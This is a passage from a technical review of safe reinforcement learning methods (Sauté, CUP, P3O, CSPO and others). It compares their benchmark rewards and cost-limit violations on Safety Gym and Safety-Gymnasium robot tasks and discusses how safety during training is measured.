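Lyapunov methods use a quantity that falls as the system settles, such as the total mechanical energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction. If the controller keeps this quantity from rising, a system that starts in a safe region bounded by a fixed value of the quantity will stay there. But someone has to find a suitable quantity first, usually from a model of the system. Sootla and colleagues observe that much of the work based on classical control, including Lyapunov methods, assumes partial knowledge of the model and a safe initial policy.

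Gaussian-process exploration doesn't need a full model of the environment, but it assumes smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar outcomes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the outcome of an untried action and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The agent starts from behaviour known to be safe and tries a new action only if even a pessimistic prediction of its outcome is acceptable.

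As a simplified example, a car is approaching a wall 2 metres away. At 2 metres per second, it needs 1 metre to stop. If the stopping distance grows by at most 1 metre for each additional metre per second, 3 metres per second must be safe to try. If the car stops from that speed in only 1.4 metres, 3.6 metres per second is safe too. The car has found its limits without hitting the wall, but only because the assumption about stopping distances was true, which it would not have been on black ice.

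Such predictions from a Gaussian process hold only with high probability, so the guarantee is probabilistic too. Ray, Nakahira and Kar note that these methods usually require a lot of computation and an initial policy that keeps the system stable. Such a policy may be available for a drone with a working autopilot, but not for an agent learning a new task from scratch.

### State augmentation without episodes

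A budget that resets at the start of each episode is no use for a machine that never stops. A wireless transmitter, for example, may have to keep its average delay under a limit for years while using as little power as possible.

Discounting doesn't solve this. Suppose the ten-step task ran forever, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 3 on the discounted cost. A steady cost of 0.3 per step would meet the limit exactly. An agent could also meet it by avoiding the risky action for 12 steps and then taking it at every step. Its discounted cost would be only 2.82, even though its long-run average cost would be 1 per step.

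Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, adapt Sauté's idea to such tasks. Their safety state $z$ starts at zero and tracks how far the agent has overspent. It rises by the cost at each step and falls by the cost allowed per step. (Its sign is the opposite of Sauté's, so a positive value means overspending.) The reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

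$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z \le 0, \\ \Lambda z^2/(2W) & \text{if } 0 < z \le W, \\ \Lambda\,(z - W/2) & \text{if } z > W. \end{cases}$$

This function $\Phi$ is called a Huber potential. Further overspending reduces the reward and repaying the debt increases it. The change per unit of debt grows with the debt, up to a maximum of $\Lambda$, so the reward at each step stays bounded, whereas Sauté's ideal penalty is infinite. Over a run, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total reward is the original total minus $\Phi$ of the final debt.

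In the endless version of the ten-step task, the limit is 0.3 per step. For a run of $T = 10{,}000$ steps, the paper sets $W = \sqrt{T} = 100$ and $\Lambda = 2/\gamma_S$, where $\gamma_S$ is the margin by which some policy is known to meet the limit. A policy that always acts safely meets it by 0.3, so $\Lambda$ is 6.67. The slope of $\Phi$ at a debt of $z$ is then $0.0667z$, which reaches 0.6 at $z = 9$. A risky action is better than a safe one only while the debt is below 9, so an agent that plans well will end up about 9 units in debt. Over 10,000 steps, that is an excess of only 0.0009 per step.

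The Lagrangian method had to find the same penalty of 0.6 by adjusting its multiplier. Here the penalty depends on a number the agent observes, so the reward function stays fixed throughout training. Yu and colleagues argue that changes in the multiplier weakened the guarantees of earlier methods.

With high probability, the new algorithm's regret and total overspending both provably grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of steps. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the limit. The best earlier bound for an algorithm with practical running time on the same class of problems grew as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, though the constants in the bounds also matter. In a 32,000-step test in a small environment, the new algorithm had less regret and less overspending than the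 method behind the earlier bound.

This result is weaker than Sauté's target in one respect: it limits only the total violation, so later costs below the limit can offset earlier ones above it. It also assumes more than Sauté does. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the designer must know the reward function, the cost function and the margin $\gamma_S$. The algorithm also needs bounds on how much the long-run value of the best policy varies between states. Only the transition probabilities may be unknown. Computation grows as $T^{5/2}$, so a run ten times as long needs about 316 times as much computation. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the same guarantees can hold with linear function approximation, a simple way to handle environments with too many states to list.

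## How much reward does each method earn within the cost limit?

The papers that introduced Sauté, CUP and P3O used different tasks, cost limits and settings, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Shared benchmarks test many methods on the same tasks with the same cost limit. When robots must keep to a speed limit, most methods stay within the cost limit and earn roughly half the reward of an unconstrained agent. When robots must find their way around obstacles, most methods exceed the cost limit, and those that stay within it usually earn very little reward.

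### Obstacles and speed limits

Safety Gym has three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) and three tasks. In Goal, the robot moves to a series of target positions. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push, it moves a box to a target. Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, keeps all of these and adds a racing car, a four-legged "ant" and several more tasks.

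In these navigation tasks, a robot incurs cost mostly by entering a hazard zone, hitting a pillar, knocking a fragile vase or colliding with a "gremlin", a moving object. It earns reward for getting closer to a goal and for reaching it, so a robot that stands still earns about zero. Each time the robot reaches a goal, a new one appears at a random location. Level 2 tasks have more obstacles than level 1 tasks.

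Velocity tasks are simpler. A simulated body, such as an ant, a humanoid or a one-legged hopper, earns reward by moving forwards and incurs cost by moving too fast. Ji and colleagues describe this cost as the robot's speed in the plane. The published scores look more like a cost of 1 for every step above some speed threshold, because the highest cost for an unconstrained agent is about 960, just under the usual 1,000 steps in an episode.

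The usual cost limit is 25 per episode for both kinds of task. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the robot is allowed up to 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

Scores from Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium aren't interchangeable, even for tasks with the same name. For Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues adjusted the point and car robots, which used to oscillate excessively, and replaced a software layer that its developers had stopped supporting after 2021. They also added harder settings, including some where the robot sees only camera images. In another, two robot hands throw and catch a ball, with a cost of 1 at each step where a certain finger joint bends more than 10 degrees to either side.

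### Fourteen tasks on the same code

The widest comparison that includes Sauté, CUP and P3O is *On-Policy Algorithms*, a set of results from the OmniSafe library's developers. They trained each method for ten million steps on six velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The results date from around 2023, when the library came out. Each cell below gives the mean reward and then the mean cost at the end of training, for six of the fourteen tasks.

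| Task | PPO, no constraint | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CUP | P3O | PPO-Sauté |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 5,978 / 958.1 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 3,099 / 14.1 | 3,216 / 18.3 | 2,637 / 20.7 | 2,979 / 16.8 |
| Hopper Velocity | 2,337 / 550.0 | 962 / 14.0 | 1,714 / 13.4 | 1,716 / 7.5 | 1,232 / 16.3 | 1,651 / 17.9 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 9,116 / 960.4 | 6,624 / 5.9 | 6,465 / 0.2 | 6,110 / 24.7 | 6,342 / 126.4 | 6,401 / 17.1 |
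| Point Goal 1 | 25.4 / 55.7 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 20.5 / 28.8 | 14.4 / 19.0 | 1.6 / 31.1 | 7.1 / 20.0 |
| Car Goal 1 | 33.4 / 58.1 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 6.1 / 36.1 | −1.1 / 50.6 | 7.1 / 21.7 |
| Car Button 1 | 17.5 / 374.0 | 0.3 / 55.5 | 0.8 / 37.9 | 1.5 / 103.2 | −2.1 / 43.8 | −1.7 / 51.9 |

The next table counts how often each method's mean cost is above 25 in all fourteen tasks. It also averages reward and cost over the eight navigation tasks, where rewards are on a similar scale. (Averaging the velocity rewards would make little sense, because a humanoid earns about 100 times as much as a swimmer.)

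| Method | Velocity tasks over the limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks over the limit (of 8) | Average navigation reward | Average navigation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 6 | 8 | 25.8 | 184 |
| CPO | 0 | 8 | 7.8 | 40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | 33 |
| CUP | 0 | 7 | 4.1 | 79 |
| PPO-Sauté | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 26 |
| P3O | 2 | 8 | −0.1 | 50 |

A count like this doesn't distinguish PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 25.8 on Point Goal 1, which is just over the limit, from CUP's 103.2 on Car Button 1. The averages give a better idea of how far over each method went.

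OmniSafe reports a spread with every mean. For a companion table, the developers define the spread as a standard deviation over ten evaluations with several random seeds, and the same definition presumably applies here. The spread measures how much single results vary. The mean of ten results varies less, so two methods can truly differ even when their spreads overlap. But without the individual results, a gap much smaller than the spread is not a good reason to choose one method over the other.

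### Half the reward under a speed limit

The cost limit of 25 is strict for the velocity tasks, where unconstrained PPO has a cost of 165 on Swimmer and between 550 and 960 on the other five. PPO-Sauté, CUP and CPO still meet the limit in all six tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeds it only on Swimmer, with a cost of 28.0. P3O exceeds it slightly on HalfCheetah, with 27.6, and by a wide margin on Humanoid, with 126.4. The Humanoid result has a spread of 194, so P3O probably met the limit in most evaluations there and had a very high cost in a few.

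When reward grows with speed, an agent that obeys a speed limit is bound to earn less. PPO-Lagrangian earns 73% of unconstrained PPO's reward on Humanoid and 43% on HalfCheetah. Most of this loss comes from the task's speed limit, so comparing the constrained methods with each other is more useful than comparing them with unconstrained PPO.

The methods earn similar rewards. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian, Sauté, CUP and CPO all earn between 2,786 and 2,946, with spreads as large as 306. On Walker2d, the five constrained methods range from 2,075 to 2,982, but CUP's spread is 1,114. On Hopper, CUP leads Sauté by 65, but Sauté's spread is 153. Gaps this small relative to the spreads are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

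A few differences are larger than the spreads. P3O earns clearly less than the other four methods on Ant and HalfCheetah. On Ant, PPO-Sauté earns 283 (9%) less than PPO-Lagrangian, with spreads of 94 and 80. On Swimmer, PPO-Sauté earns 36 at a cost of only 3.4, while CPO and CUP earn about 65, but their spreads are over 40.

Sauté's advantage in these tasks is that its cost varies less, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.4, compared with 4.5 to 20.5 for CUP. On Ant, Sauté's mean cost is 16.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so a result above the limit of 25 would be very unusual. CUP's mean is 18.3 with a standard deviation of 17.1. The limit is less than half a standard deviation above that mean, so a good share of CUP's evaluations probably exceeded it. The means alone don't show this difference, which we would expect because Sauté constrains the cost of every episode and CUP constrains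 the average.

Sauté also typically leaves about a third of its allowed cost unused. Simmer, a follow-up that changes the safety budget during training, recovered some of the lost reward in the same tests. With PPO as the base algorithm, Simmer earned 3,188 on Walker2d against Sauté's 2,411, and 78 on Swimmer against 36, and stayed under the cost limit in both.

### Little reward around obstacles

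The limit is much harder to meet in the navigation tasks. The two Goal tasks at level 1 are the easiest, because unconstrained PPO incurs a cost of about 56 to 58 and an agent only has to reduce that by a little over half. In the other six tasks, PPO's cost is between 6 and 15 times the limit.

PPO-Sauté has the best safety record in these eight tasks but earns very little reward. It earns about 7 on each of the two easy Goal tasks. In the other six, it earns between −1.9 and 0.9, about what a robot would earn by staying at its starting position, while unconstrained PPO earns between 17 and 30.

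Sauté exceeds the cost limit in two tasks, Car Button 1 and Car Button 2, with mean costs of 51.9 and 47.3. It also earns less than zero reward in both. This may be partly because Sauté gives the agent no reason to limit further harm once it has exceeded the limit.

The averages for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Sauté look like a trade-off between reward and cost. CPO earns the most reward and exceeds the cost limit by the most, PPO-Lagrangian is in the middle on both, and PPO-Sauté is lowest on both. Their ranking depends on how much exceeding the limit matters. On Point Goal 1, CPO's mean cost is 15% over the limit, but it earns nearly three times as much reward as PPO-Sauté, a gap well outside the spreads. CPO is the better choice if the cost represents scuffed furniture, but the overrun may rule it out if the cost represents injuries.

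On average, PPO-Lagrangian earns slightly more reward than CUP at less than half the cost. P3O earns nothing and has a higher cost than PPO-Lagrangian, so neither CUP nor P3O offers a trade-off between reward and cost. These averages are uncertain because CUP's costs vary widely in the hardest tasks (174 with a spread of 164 on Car Button 2, and 107 with a spread of 204 on Point Goal 2). The rewards of CUP and PPO-Lagrangian also overlap in all eight tasks, so the difference in reward may be noise. Noise doesn't explain P3O's low reward on Point Goal 1, which was 1.6 with a spread of 3.0, compared with 13.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 14.4 for CUP.

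On Point Goal 2, P3O earns a reward of only 0.3, yet its mean cost is 65.8, with a spread three times as large (195.8). Nine evaluations with no cost and one with a cost of 650 would give almost exactly these cost figures. The robot may have stopped trying to reach its goals and sometimes come to rest inside a hazard zone. This is a guess, but it fits both the low reward and the uneven costs.

*SB-TRPO* (2025), which introduces a newer method for strict constraints, says that a large penalty can make a policy too cautious to complete its task. The policy then has trouble recovering, particularly when the cost is rare or is only ever 0 or 1. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, an agent that stops moving no longer learns that a careful route to the goal would have been acceptable. P3O seems especially prone to this problem because its penalty factor is fixed and fairly large. *SB-TRPO*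 also says that in CPO and similar methods, keeping every update within the limit can restrict the update's direction or shrink it to almost nothing, which slows learning and keeps the reward low.

### The algorithm underneath

CPO's lead in reward comes partly from TRPO, the algorithm it builds on. OmniSafe's developers ran several of the safety methods with both PPO and TRPO, and in the easy Goal tasks, switching between the two changed reward by more than most of the gaps between safety methods.

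| Method | Point Goal 1: on PPO | Point Goal 1: on TRPO | Car Goal 1: on PPO | Car Goal 1: on TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 13.0 / 25.8 | 18.5 / 23.0 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 27.0 / 26.8 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 8.4 / 25.7 | 19.2 / 21.4 | 10.6 / 30.7 | 25.5 / 28.9 |
| Sauté | 7.1 / 20.0 | 16.2 / 29.9 | 7.1 / 21.7 | 16.7 / 23.6 |

On Car Goal 1, changing from PPO to TRPO at least doubled the reward of all three methods. Sauté on TRPO earned 16.7 there and still met the limit on average, so the safety budget alone doesn't explain its poor score on PPO. Its spread was 10.6, so some evaluations went much better than others. Over all eight navigation tasks, Sauté on TRPO averaged a reward of 3.2 and exceeded the limit in three.

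CUP and P3O both use PPO's clipping, so it is fairer to compare them with the PPO versions of the other methods. CUP earns about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian but does worse on cost, and P3O does worse than PPO-Lagrangian on both.

TRPO doesn't solve the harder tasks, though. In the six navigation tasks other than the easy Goal ones, no Lagrangian, projection, penalty or safety-budget method that met the limit earned more than 4.6. PPO-Lagrangian earned that on Point Button 1, where unconstrained PPO earned 27.0. Methods that end an episode when its cost reaches the limit of 25 earned up to 9.5 in the same tasks, so the other methods could have earned more within the limit.

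### Safety-Gymnasium's own scores

Ji and colleagues published a broader table with Safety-Gymnasium. It covers eight safety methods, but not Sauté or P3O, on 20 navigation tasks and the same six velocity tasks. They report each reward as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's reward and each cost as a fraction of the cost limit.

| Method | Navigation tasks over the limit (of 20) | Median navigation reward, as a share of PPO's | Velocity tasks over the limit (of 6) |
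|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 26% | 1 |
| CUP | 9 | 25% | 0 |
| CPO | 12 | 57% | 0 |

In Ji and colleagues' table, CPO again earns more than PPO-Lagrangian and exceeds the limit more often. CUP looks better than it did in OmniSafe's results, where it exceeded the limit in seven of eight navigation tasks. The two tables cover different sets of tasks, but their scores also differ on the tasks they share. On Car Goal 1, CUP's mean cost is about 16 in Ji and colleagues' table and 36 in OmniSafe's.

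The two tables aren't independent evidence, either, so their agreement on the velocity tasks is weaker support than two separate experiments would give. Ji was first author of both the OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium papers, and the tables evidently share some training runs. For unconstrained PPO, OmniSafe's costs on all six velocity tasks, divided by 25, equal Safety-Gymnasium's.

The paper's table shows four exceptions to the claim in its text that every safety method kept its average cost within the limit in the velocity tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded the limit on Swimmer by 11% and 30%, respectively. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by 1% on HalfCheetah and had more than twice the permitted cost on Humanoid. The broader claim still mostly holds, since PPO-Lagrangian cut the velocity tasks' cost by 98% on average and lost 45% of the reward.

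Ji and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two groups of tasks to randomness. The velocity tasks are fairly predictable, so the methods settle on similar policies. The navigation tasks vary much more between episodes, so costs oscillate and the best method changes from task to task. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because a robot can also control its own speed at every step, whereas avoiding a hazard may require it to plan a detour well in advance.

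Constrained methods sometimes earned more reward than unconstrained PPO. In Point Push, CUP earned 2.3 times as much as PPO while incurring only 80% of the allowed cost, and the Lagrangian method RCPO earned 5.3 times as much. Unconstrained PPO must have learned that task badly, so its score is a poor measure of how much reward was available.

In Ant Push, by contrast, seven of the eight safety methods had zero recorded cost, though the limit was 25, and none of the seven earned more than 33% of PPO's reward. A low cost in these tables may therefore mean either that an agent learned to do the task carefully or that it barely attempted the task, and the reward is needed to tell which.

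The paper also includes velocity tasks in which several agents share one body, for instance by each controlling some of an ant's joints. Ji and colleagues tested multi-agent versions of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on seven such tasks. The Lagrangian version met the limit in all seven and earned between 28% and 60% of the unconstrained reward. In six of the tasks its cost was 2% of the limit or less, so it too was far more cautious than necessary. The CPO version exceeded the limit in four tasks, by up to 30%.

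### CSPO and the comparisons of 2026

The newest detailed scores for CUP and P3O come from Belouadah and colleagues' tests of CSPO, their Lagrangian method with an added correction for excess cost. Let $g$ be the estimated excess cost of the policy and $\nabla g$ its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The price that CSPO applies is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, g)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

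where $\lambda$ is the ordinary multiplier, $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The fraction in the formula is based on the shortest step back to the limit, which would have length $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ if the cost were linear in the parameters. In the ten-step task at $p = 0.5$, the excess $g$ is 2 and the cost rises by 10 per unit of $p$, so that step is 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the correction aims to cover 85% of that distance, bringing $p$ down to 0.33. For the same excess, the squared gradient in the formula makes the step smaller where the cost is steeper.

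The reward pulls the other way, so the policy won't actually move that far. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough update lowers the cost when the excess is above a threshold, which is smaller for larger $\alpha$. Below the threshold the cost may still fall, for example because the multiplier is already high. With reward counted per step and cost per episode, as in their formula, the threshold in the ten-step task is 7.06 for $\alpha = 0.85$. With the multiplier at zero, this is also the excess at which the correction exactly balances the pull of the reward. The largest possible excess in that task is 7, so the correction can never lower the cost without help from the multiplier. At $p = 0.5$, the correction supplies 0.017 of the 0.06 weight on cost needed to balance reward and cost, and the multiplier has to supply the rest.

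Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on five velocity and four navigation tasks. They used OmniSafe's versions of the other methods, a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and five seeds. The scores are interquartile means over the last 100 of 500 rounds. An interquartile mean averages only the middle half of the results, so a few extreme runs can't dominate it. EPO is the penalty method that mixes a linear and a squared penalty.

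| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 2,755 / 13.9 |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 5,746 / 13.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 2,798 / 24.2 | 2,102 / 10.9 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,340 / 12.1 |
| Swimmer | 91.4 / 4.8 | 64.3 / 30.5 | 67.1 / 24.7 | 41.9 / 19.2 |
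| Car Button | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.1 / 24.2 |
| Car Goal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 25.1 / 25.2 |
| Point Button | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 6.4 / 24.3 |
| Point Goal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 20.2 / 24.6 |

CSPO met the cost limit in all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian met it in five. This is the most informative comparison in the paper, because CSPO with $\alpha = 0$ is PPO-Lagrangian and both used the same multiplier settings. CSPO also earned more reward in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Car Goal, where PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit. But the 95% confidence intervals for reward overlap in every task except Hopper, so the evidence that the correction controls cost is stronger than the evidence that it raises reward.

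CUP and P3O performed worse than CSPO. On Ant, CUP earned 2,840 at a cost of 26.6, which is 12% less reward than CSPO and slightly over the limit. On Point Button, it earned 3.6 at a cost of 30.1, about a third of CSPO's reward. On Hopper, P3O met the limit with a cost of 24.4 and earned 1,255, a quarter less than CSPO, whose cost was much further below the limit. CUP's reward on Point Button and P3O's on Hopper are close to those in OmniSafe's older table.

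The paper's claim that CSPO consistently has the best returns in the velocity tasks is wrong for HalfCheetah. FOCOPS, PID-Lagrangian, EPO and the trust-region method C-TRPO all earned more than CSPO there while meeting the cost limit, with FOCOPS the highest at 2,871. Belouadah and colleagues' conference poster compares CSPO with a "best baseline" on six tasks but omits HalfCheetah. For Hopper, the poster lists a baseline return of 1,559, but the paper reports that C-TRPO earned 1,597 within the limit. CSPO's return is higher than both, but its lead over C-TRPO is within the confidence intervals. CSPO's lead over the poster's baseline is clear on Humanoid and less certain on Ant, Point Goal and Point Button, where the intervals overlap.

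CSPO also had a tuning advantage, because Belouadah and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.85 for the velocity tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks but kept P3O's penalty factor at 20 for every task. They also tried setting $\alpha$ automatically from the size of the current violation, which controlled cost about as well but did not consistently earn more reward than a well-tuned fixed value. They acknowledge that CSPO depends on accurate estimates of the cost gradient, which get noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly. Many navigation tasks have costs like this, although CSPO did well in the ones they tested.

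The most surprising results in the table are PPO-Lagrangian's rewards of 21.8 on Point Goal and 27.7 on Car Goal. In OmniSafe's level 1 results, it earned 13.0 and 13.3 with the same library and the same number of training steps. The two papers average their scores differently, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. If the tasks are the same level, a cost limit of 25 reduces reward less than the older results suggest. CSPO earned 94% of unconstrained PPO's reward in OmniSafe's table on Point Goal and 81% on Car Goal. The large loss of reward in the 2023 results would then be mostly a failure of training, at least in the easy Goal tasks.

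Button tasks are still difficult. CSPO earned little more than a third of unconstrained PPO's reward on Point Button, and only 0.7 on Car Button, where PPO earned 17.5. No method in the new comparison earned much more than 1 on Car Button, whether or not it met the cost limit.

Belouadah and colleagues did not include Sauté, so their results can't show whether it would have improved as much as PPO-Lagrangian did. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits each constrained update into simpler problems that need only first-order gradients. It reports beating its baselines on both reward and constraint satisfaction in most tasks. CSPO's results on HalfCheetah are a reason to check this claim task by task.

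## Do the methods keep the agent safe while it is still learning?

None of the three methods keeps the agent safe from the start of training. In the Sauté paper, Sootla and colleagues call safety violations during training a major problem for the whole field. They suggest that Sauté's value estimates, which already reflect the risk of running out of safety budget, could help make training safer, but they did not test this.

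Early violations happen because an agent has to incur cost before it can learn what causes it. An untrained policy acts almost at random, and every method must run that policy to collect its first batch of data. In OmniSafe's benchmark a batch is 20,000 steps, so about 20 full-length episodes pass before any method has changed anything. CUP and P3O need those episodes to estimate which actions are costly. A Sauté agent has to overspend and receive the penalty before it learns to act on its remaining budget. (A shield avoids the problem only because its designer already knows which actions are harmful.)

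The methods start to differ in the second batch. Suppose an untrained agent in the ten-step task takes the risky action half the time. The table shows the share of episodes over the limit in each batch, assuming exact measurements and a clipping range of 0.2. CUP's multiplier starts at zero and uses its published step size. The Sauté column is for an agent that learns only to avoid the risky action once its budget is empty, and keeps taking it half the time before that.

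| Batch | P3O | CUP | Sauté |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 62% | 90% | 78% |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 67% |
| 4 | 35% | 80% | 43% |
| 5 | 35% | 57% | 0% |
| 6 | 35% | 35% | 0% |

P3O improves fastest because its penalty applies in full at the first update. CUP gets worse at first, then improves, because its multiplier lags. Sauté improves slowly at first because clipping limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour, but it is the only method that reaches zero. P3O stays at 35%, and CUP dips below 35% before settling there, because both constrain only the average.

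With 30 episodes per batch, P3O would break the limit in about 129 of the first 300 episodes and Sauté in about 81, even though P3O broke it less often in the second, third and fourth batches. A real Sauté agent learns from noisy data, so its violations wouldn't fall to zero so neatly. Still, the example shows that a method that is safer in a short run may break the limit more often over a long one.

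### How to count the damage

Researchers measure safety during training in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions. An example is the agent described earlier, which spends 100 episodes at $p = 0.5$ and the next 900 at $p = 0.2$.

| Measure | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 2,300 | Grows with the length of training |
| Cost rate | 0.23 per step | Lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones |
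| Cumulative violation | 0.07 | Uses average cost, so it misses single bad episodes |
| Share of episodes over the limit | 19% | Counts a cost of 4 the same as a cost of 10 |
| Worst episode | Probably 9 | Depends on a single episode |

Cumulative violation is the newest of these. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs simulated robots on graphics processors, define it as

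$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\ 0\big)\, dt,$$

where $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average episode cost of the policy after $t$ training steps, $d$ is the cost limit, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by half the limit, averaged over training. In the example, the average cost is 5 for the first tenth of training, which is two thirds over the limit, and is within the limit after that. A tenth of two thirds is 0.07. Unlike the cost rate, this measure gives no credit for later episodes below the limit.

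The right measure depends on the harm. Total cost suits wear on a motor, which adds up whether or not any one episode goes over the limit. If going over the limit means a person gets hurt, the share of episodes that go over it and the worst episode matter more.

### OmniSafe's case study

OmniSafe's *Case Study* examines every training episode, not just the final policy. It makes two comparisons of four methods each, on four tasks, with five random seeds and ten million steps per run. It plots each method's distribution of episode costs against the limit and draws qualitative conclusions.

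PPO-Lagrangian, which appears in both comparisons, has the largest swings in cost. OmniSafe attributes these swings to the difficulty of choosing the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. PID control of the multiplier markedly reduces the most extreme costs, as its theory predicts. P3O earns slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, but its cost swings less and less of its cost distribution is above the limit. The projection method PCPO differs from CPO in similar ways. According to the case study, CUP keeps its cost distribution below the limit, and PPO-Sauté has less extreme costs and a safer cost distribution than PPO-Lagrangian.

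OmniSafe removed data points more than three standard deviations from the mean before plotting the cost distributions. This is a common way to tidy a plot, but a poor choice for a safety measure because it deletes the worst episodes. Suppose that 99% of a method's episodes have a cost of 20 and 1% have a cost of 500. The mean is 24.8 and the standard deviation is about 48, so the rule discards anything above 168, and every remaining episode has a cost of 20.

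If 15% of the episodes cost 500, the standard deviation is so large that the rule removes none of them. In general, when every episode has one of two costs, low or high, the rule removes all the high-cost episodes if they make up less than 10% of the total. Because it hides only rare disasters, the rule favours a method like Sauté, whose overruns should be rare, as they were in Sootla and colleagues' Point Goal test.

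The praise for CUP is also hard to reconcile with OmniSafe's own benchmark, where CUP's final average cost was over the limit in seven of eight navigation tasks. The praise and the benchmark could both be right. On Point Goal 2, for example, CUP's mean cost and spread are roughly what would result if a fifth of evaluations cost about 500 and the rest cost nothing. Most episodes would then be within the limit, but the agent would still be dangerous. *SB-TRPO* describes how trained agents behaved, and calls CUP and PPO-Lagrangian "reckless with hazards" on one task. On another, it rates CUP as less unsafe than the Lagrangian methods and P3O as the least unsafe of all.

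### Newer measurements of training violations

The best data on violations during training come from Tomilin and colleagues, who tested PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on eight tasks at the easiest of three difficulty levels. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. They measured cumulative violation and reward efficiency, which is the average reward over all of training divided by the best final reward on that task. An agent that learns a good policy early has a reward efficiency close to 1.

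P3O learned fastest, with a mean efficiency of 0.59 against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PID-Lagrangian, but it had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, where a robot orbits a fixed point inside a boundary. On Humanoid Velocity, its cumulative violation score was above 1, meaning that its cost exceeded the limit of 25 by an average of more than 25 over training. PID-Lagrangian had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, although their final results were close.

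These results contradict OmniSafe's description of P3O as the safer choice during training. The penalty factor may be one reason. Tomilin and colleagues describe a version of P3O that raises the factor gradually while the agent is over the limit, so the penalty is weakest at the start, when an untrained agent most needs it. A factor that starts at 20 would penalize violations more heavily from the first update.

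On Humanoid Velocity, all four methods finished within the limit, but every method except FOCOPS exceeded it during training, a difference that a table of final scores would not show. FOCOPS barely learned the task, so its lack of violations is less impressive. In Point Push and Point Circle, every method had noticeable violations, which the researchers attribute to the agent having to discover unsafe behaviour before it can avoid it. No method ever exceeded the limit on two other tasks, but even unconstrained PPO finished within it there, so those results are little evidence of safety.

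Cumulative violation is divided by the length of training, so early violations carry less weight in longer runs. The same early burst counts for a fiftieth as much in a run of 500 million steps as in one of 10 million. Comparing two methods over the same number of steps is fair, but a low score doesn't mean that the early damage was small. The measure also uses the cost of evaluation episodes, so if evaluation leaves out the random exploration of training, the agent's real cost while learning may be higher.

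Tomilin and colleagues tested only the final policies for Sauté, and they did not test CUP. PPO-Sauté finished within the limit on three of the eight tasks at the easiest level, two at the middle level and one at the hardest. On most tasks it behaved much like unconstrained PPO, so in this benchmark Sauté was often still breaking the limit when training stopped.

*SteinGate* (2026), which introduces a method designed to react to the highest-cost episodes, shows Sauté's costs during training. PPO-Sauté and its follow-up Simmer often exceeded the limit, but by less than PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO's cost stayed close to the limit or above it for long periods. The SteinGate method kept closest to the limit, though researchers usually tune their own method most carefully.

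When a task has several constraints, a single total of violations can hide which constraint the agent keeps breaking. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which presents a set of planning problems from operations research, plots the violations of each constraint separately over training for eight algorithms, including CPO and P3O.

### Simmer: start strict, then relax

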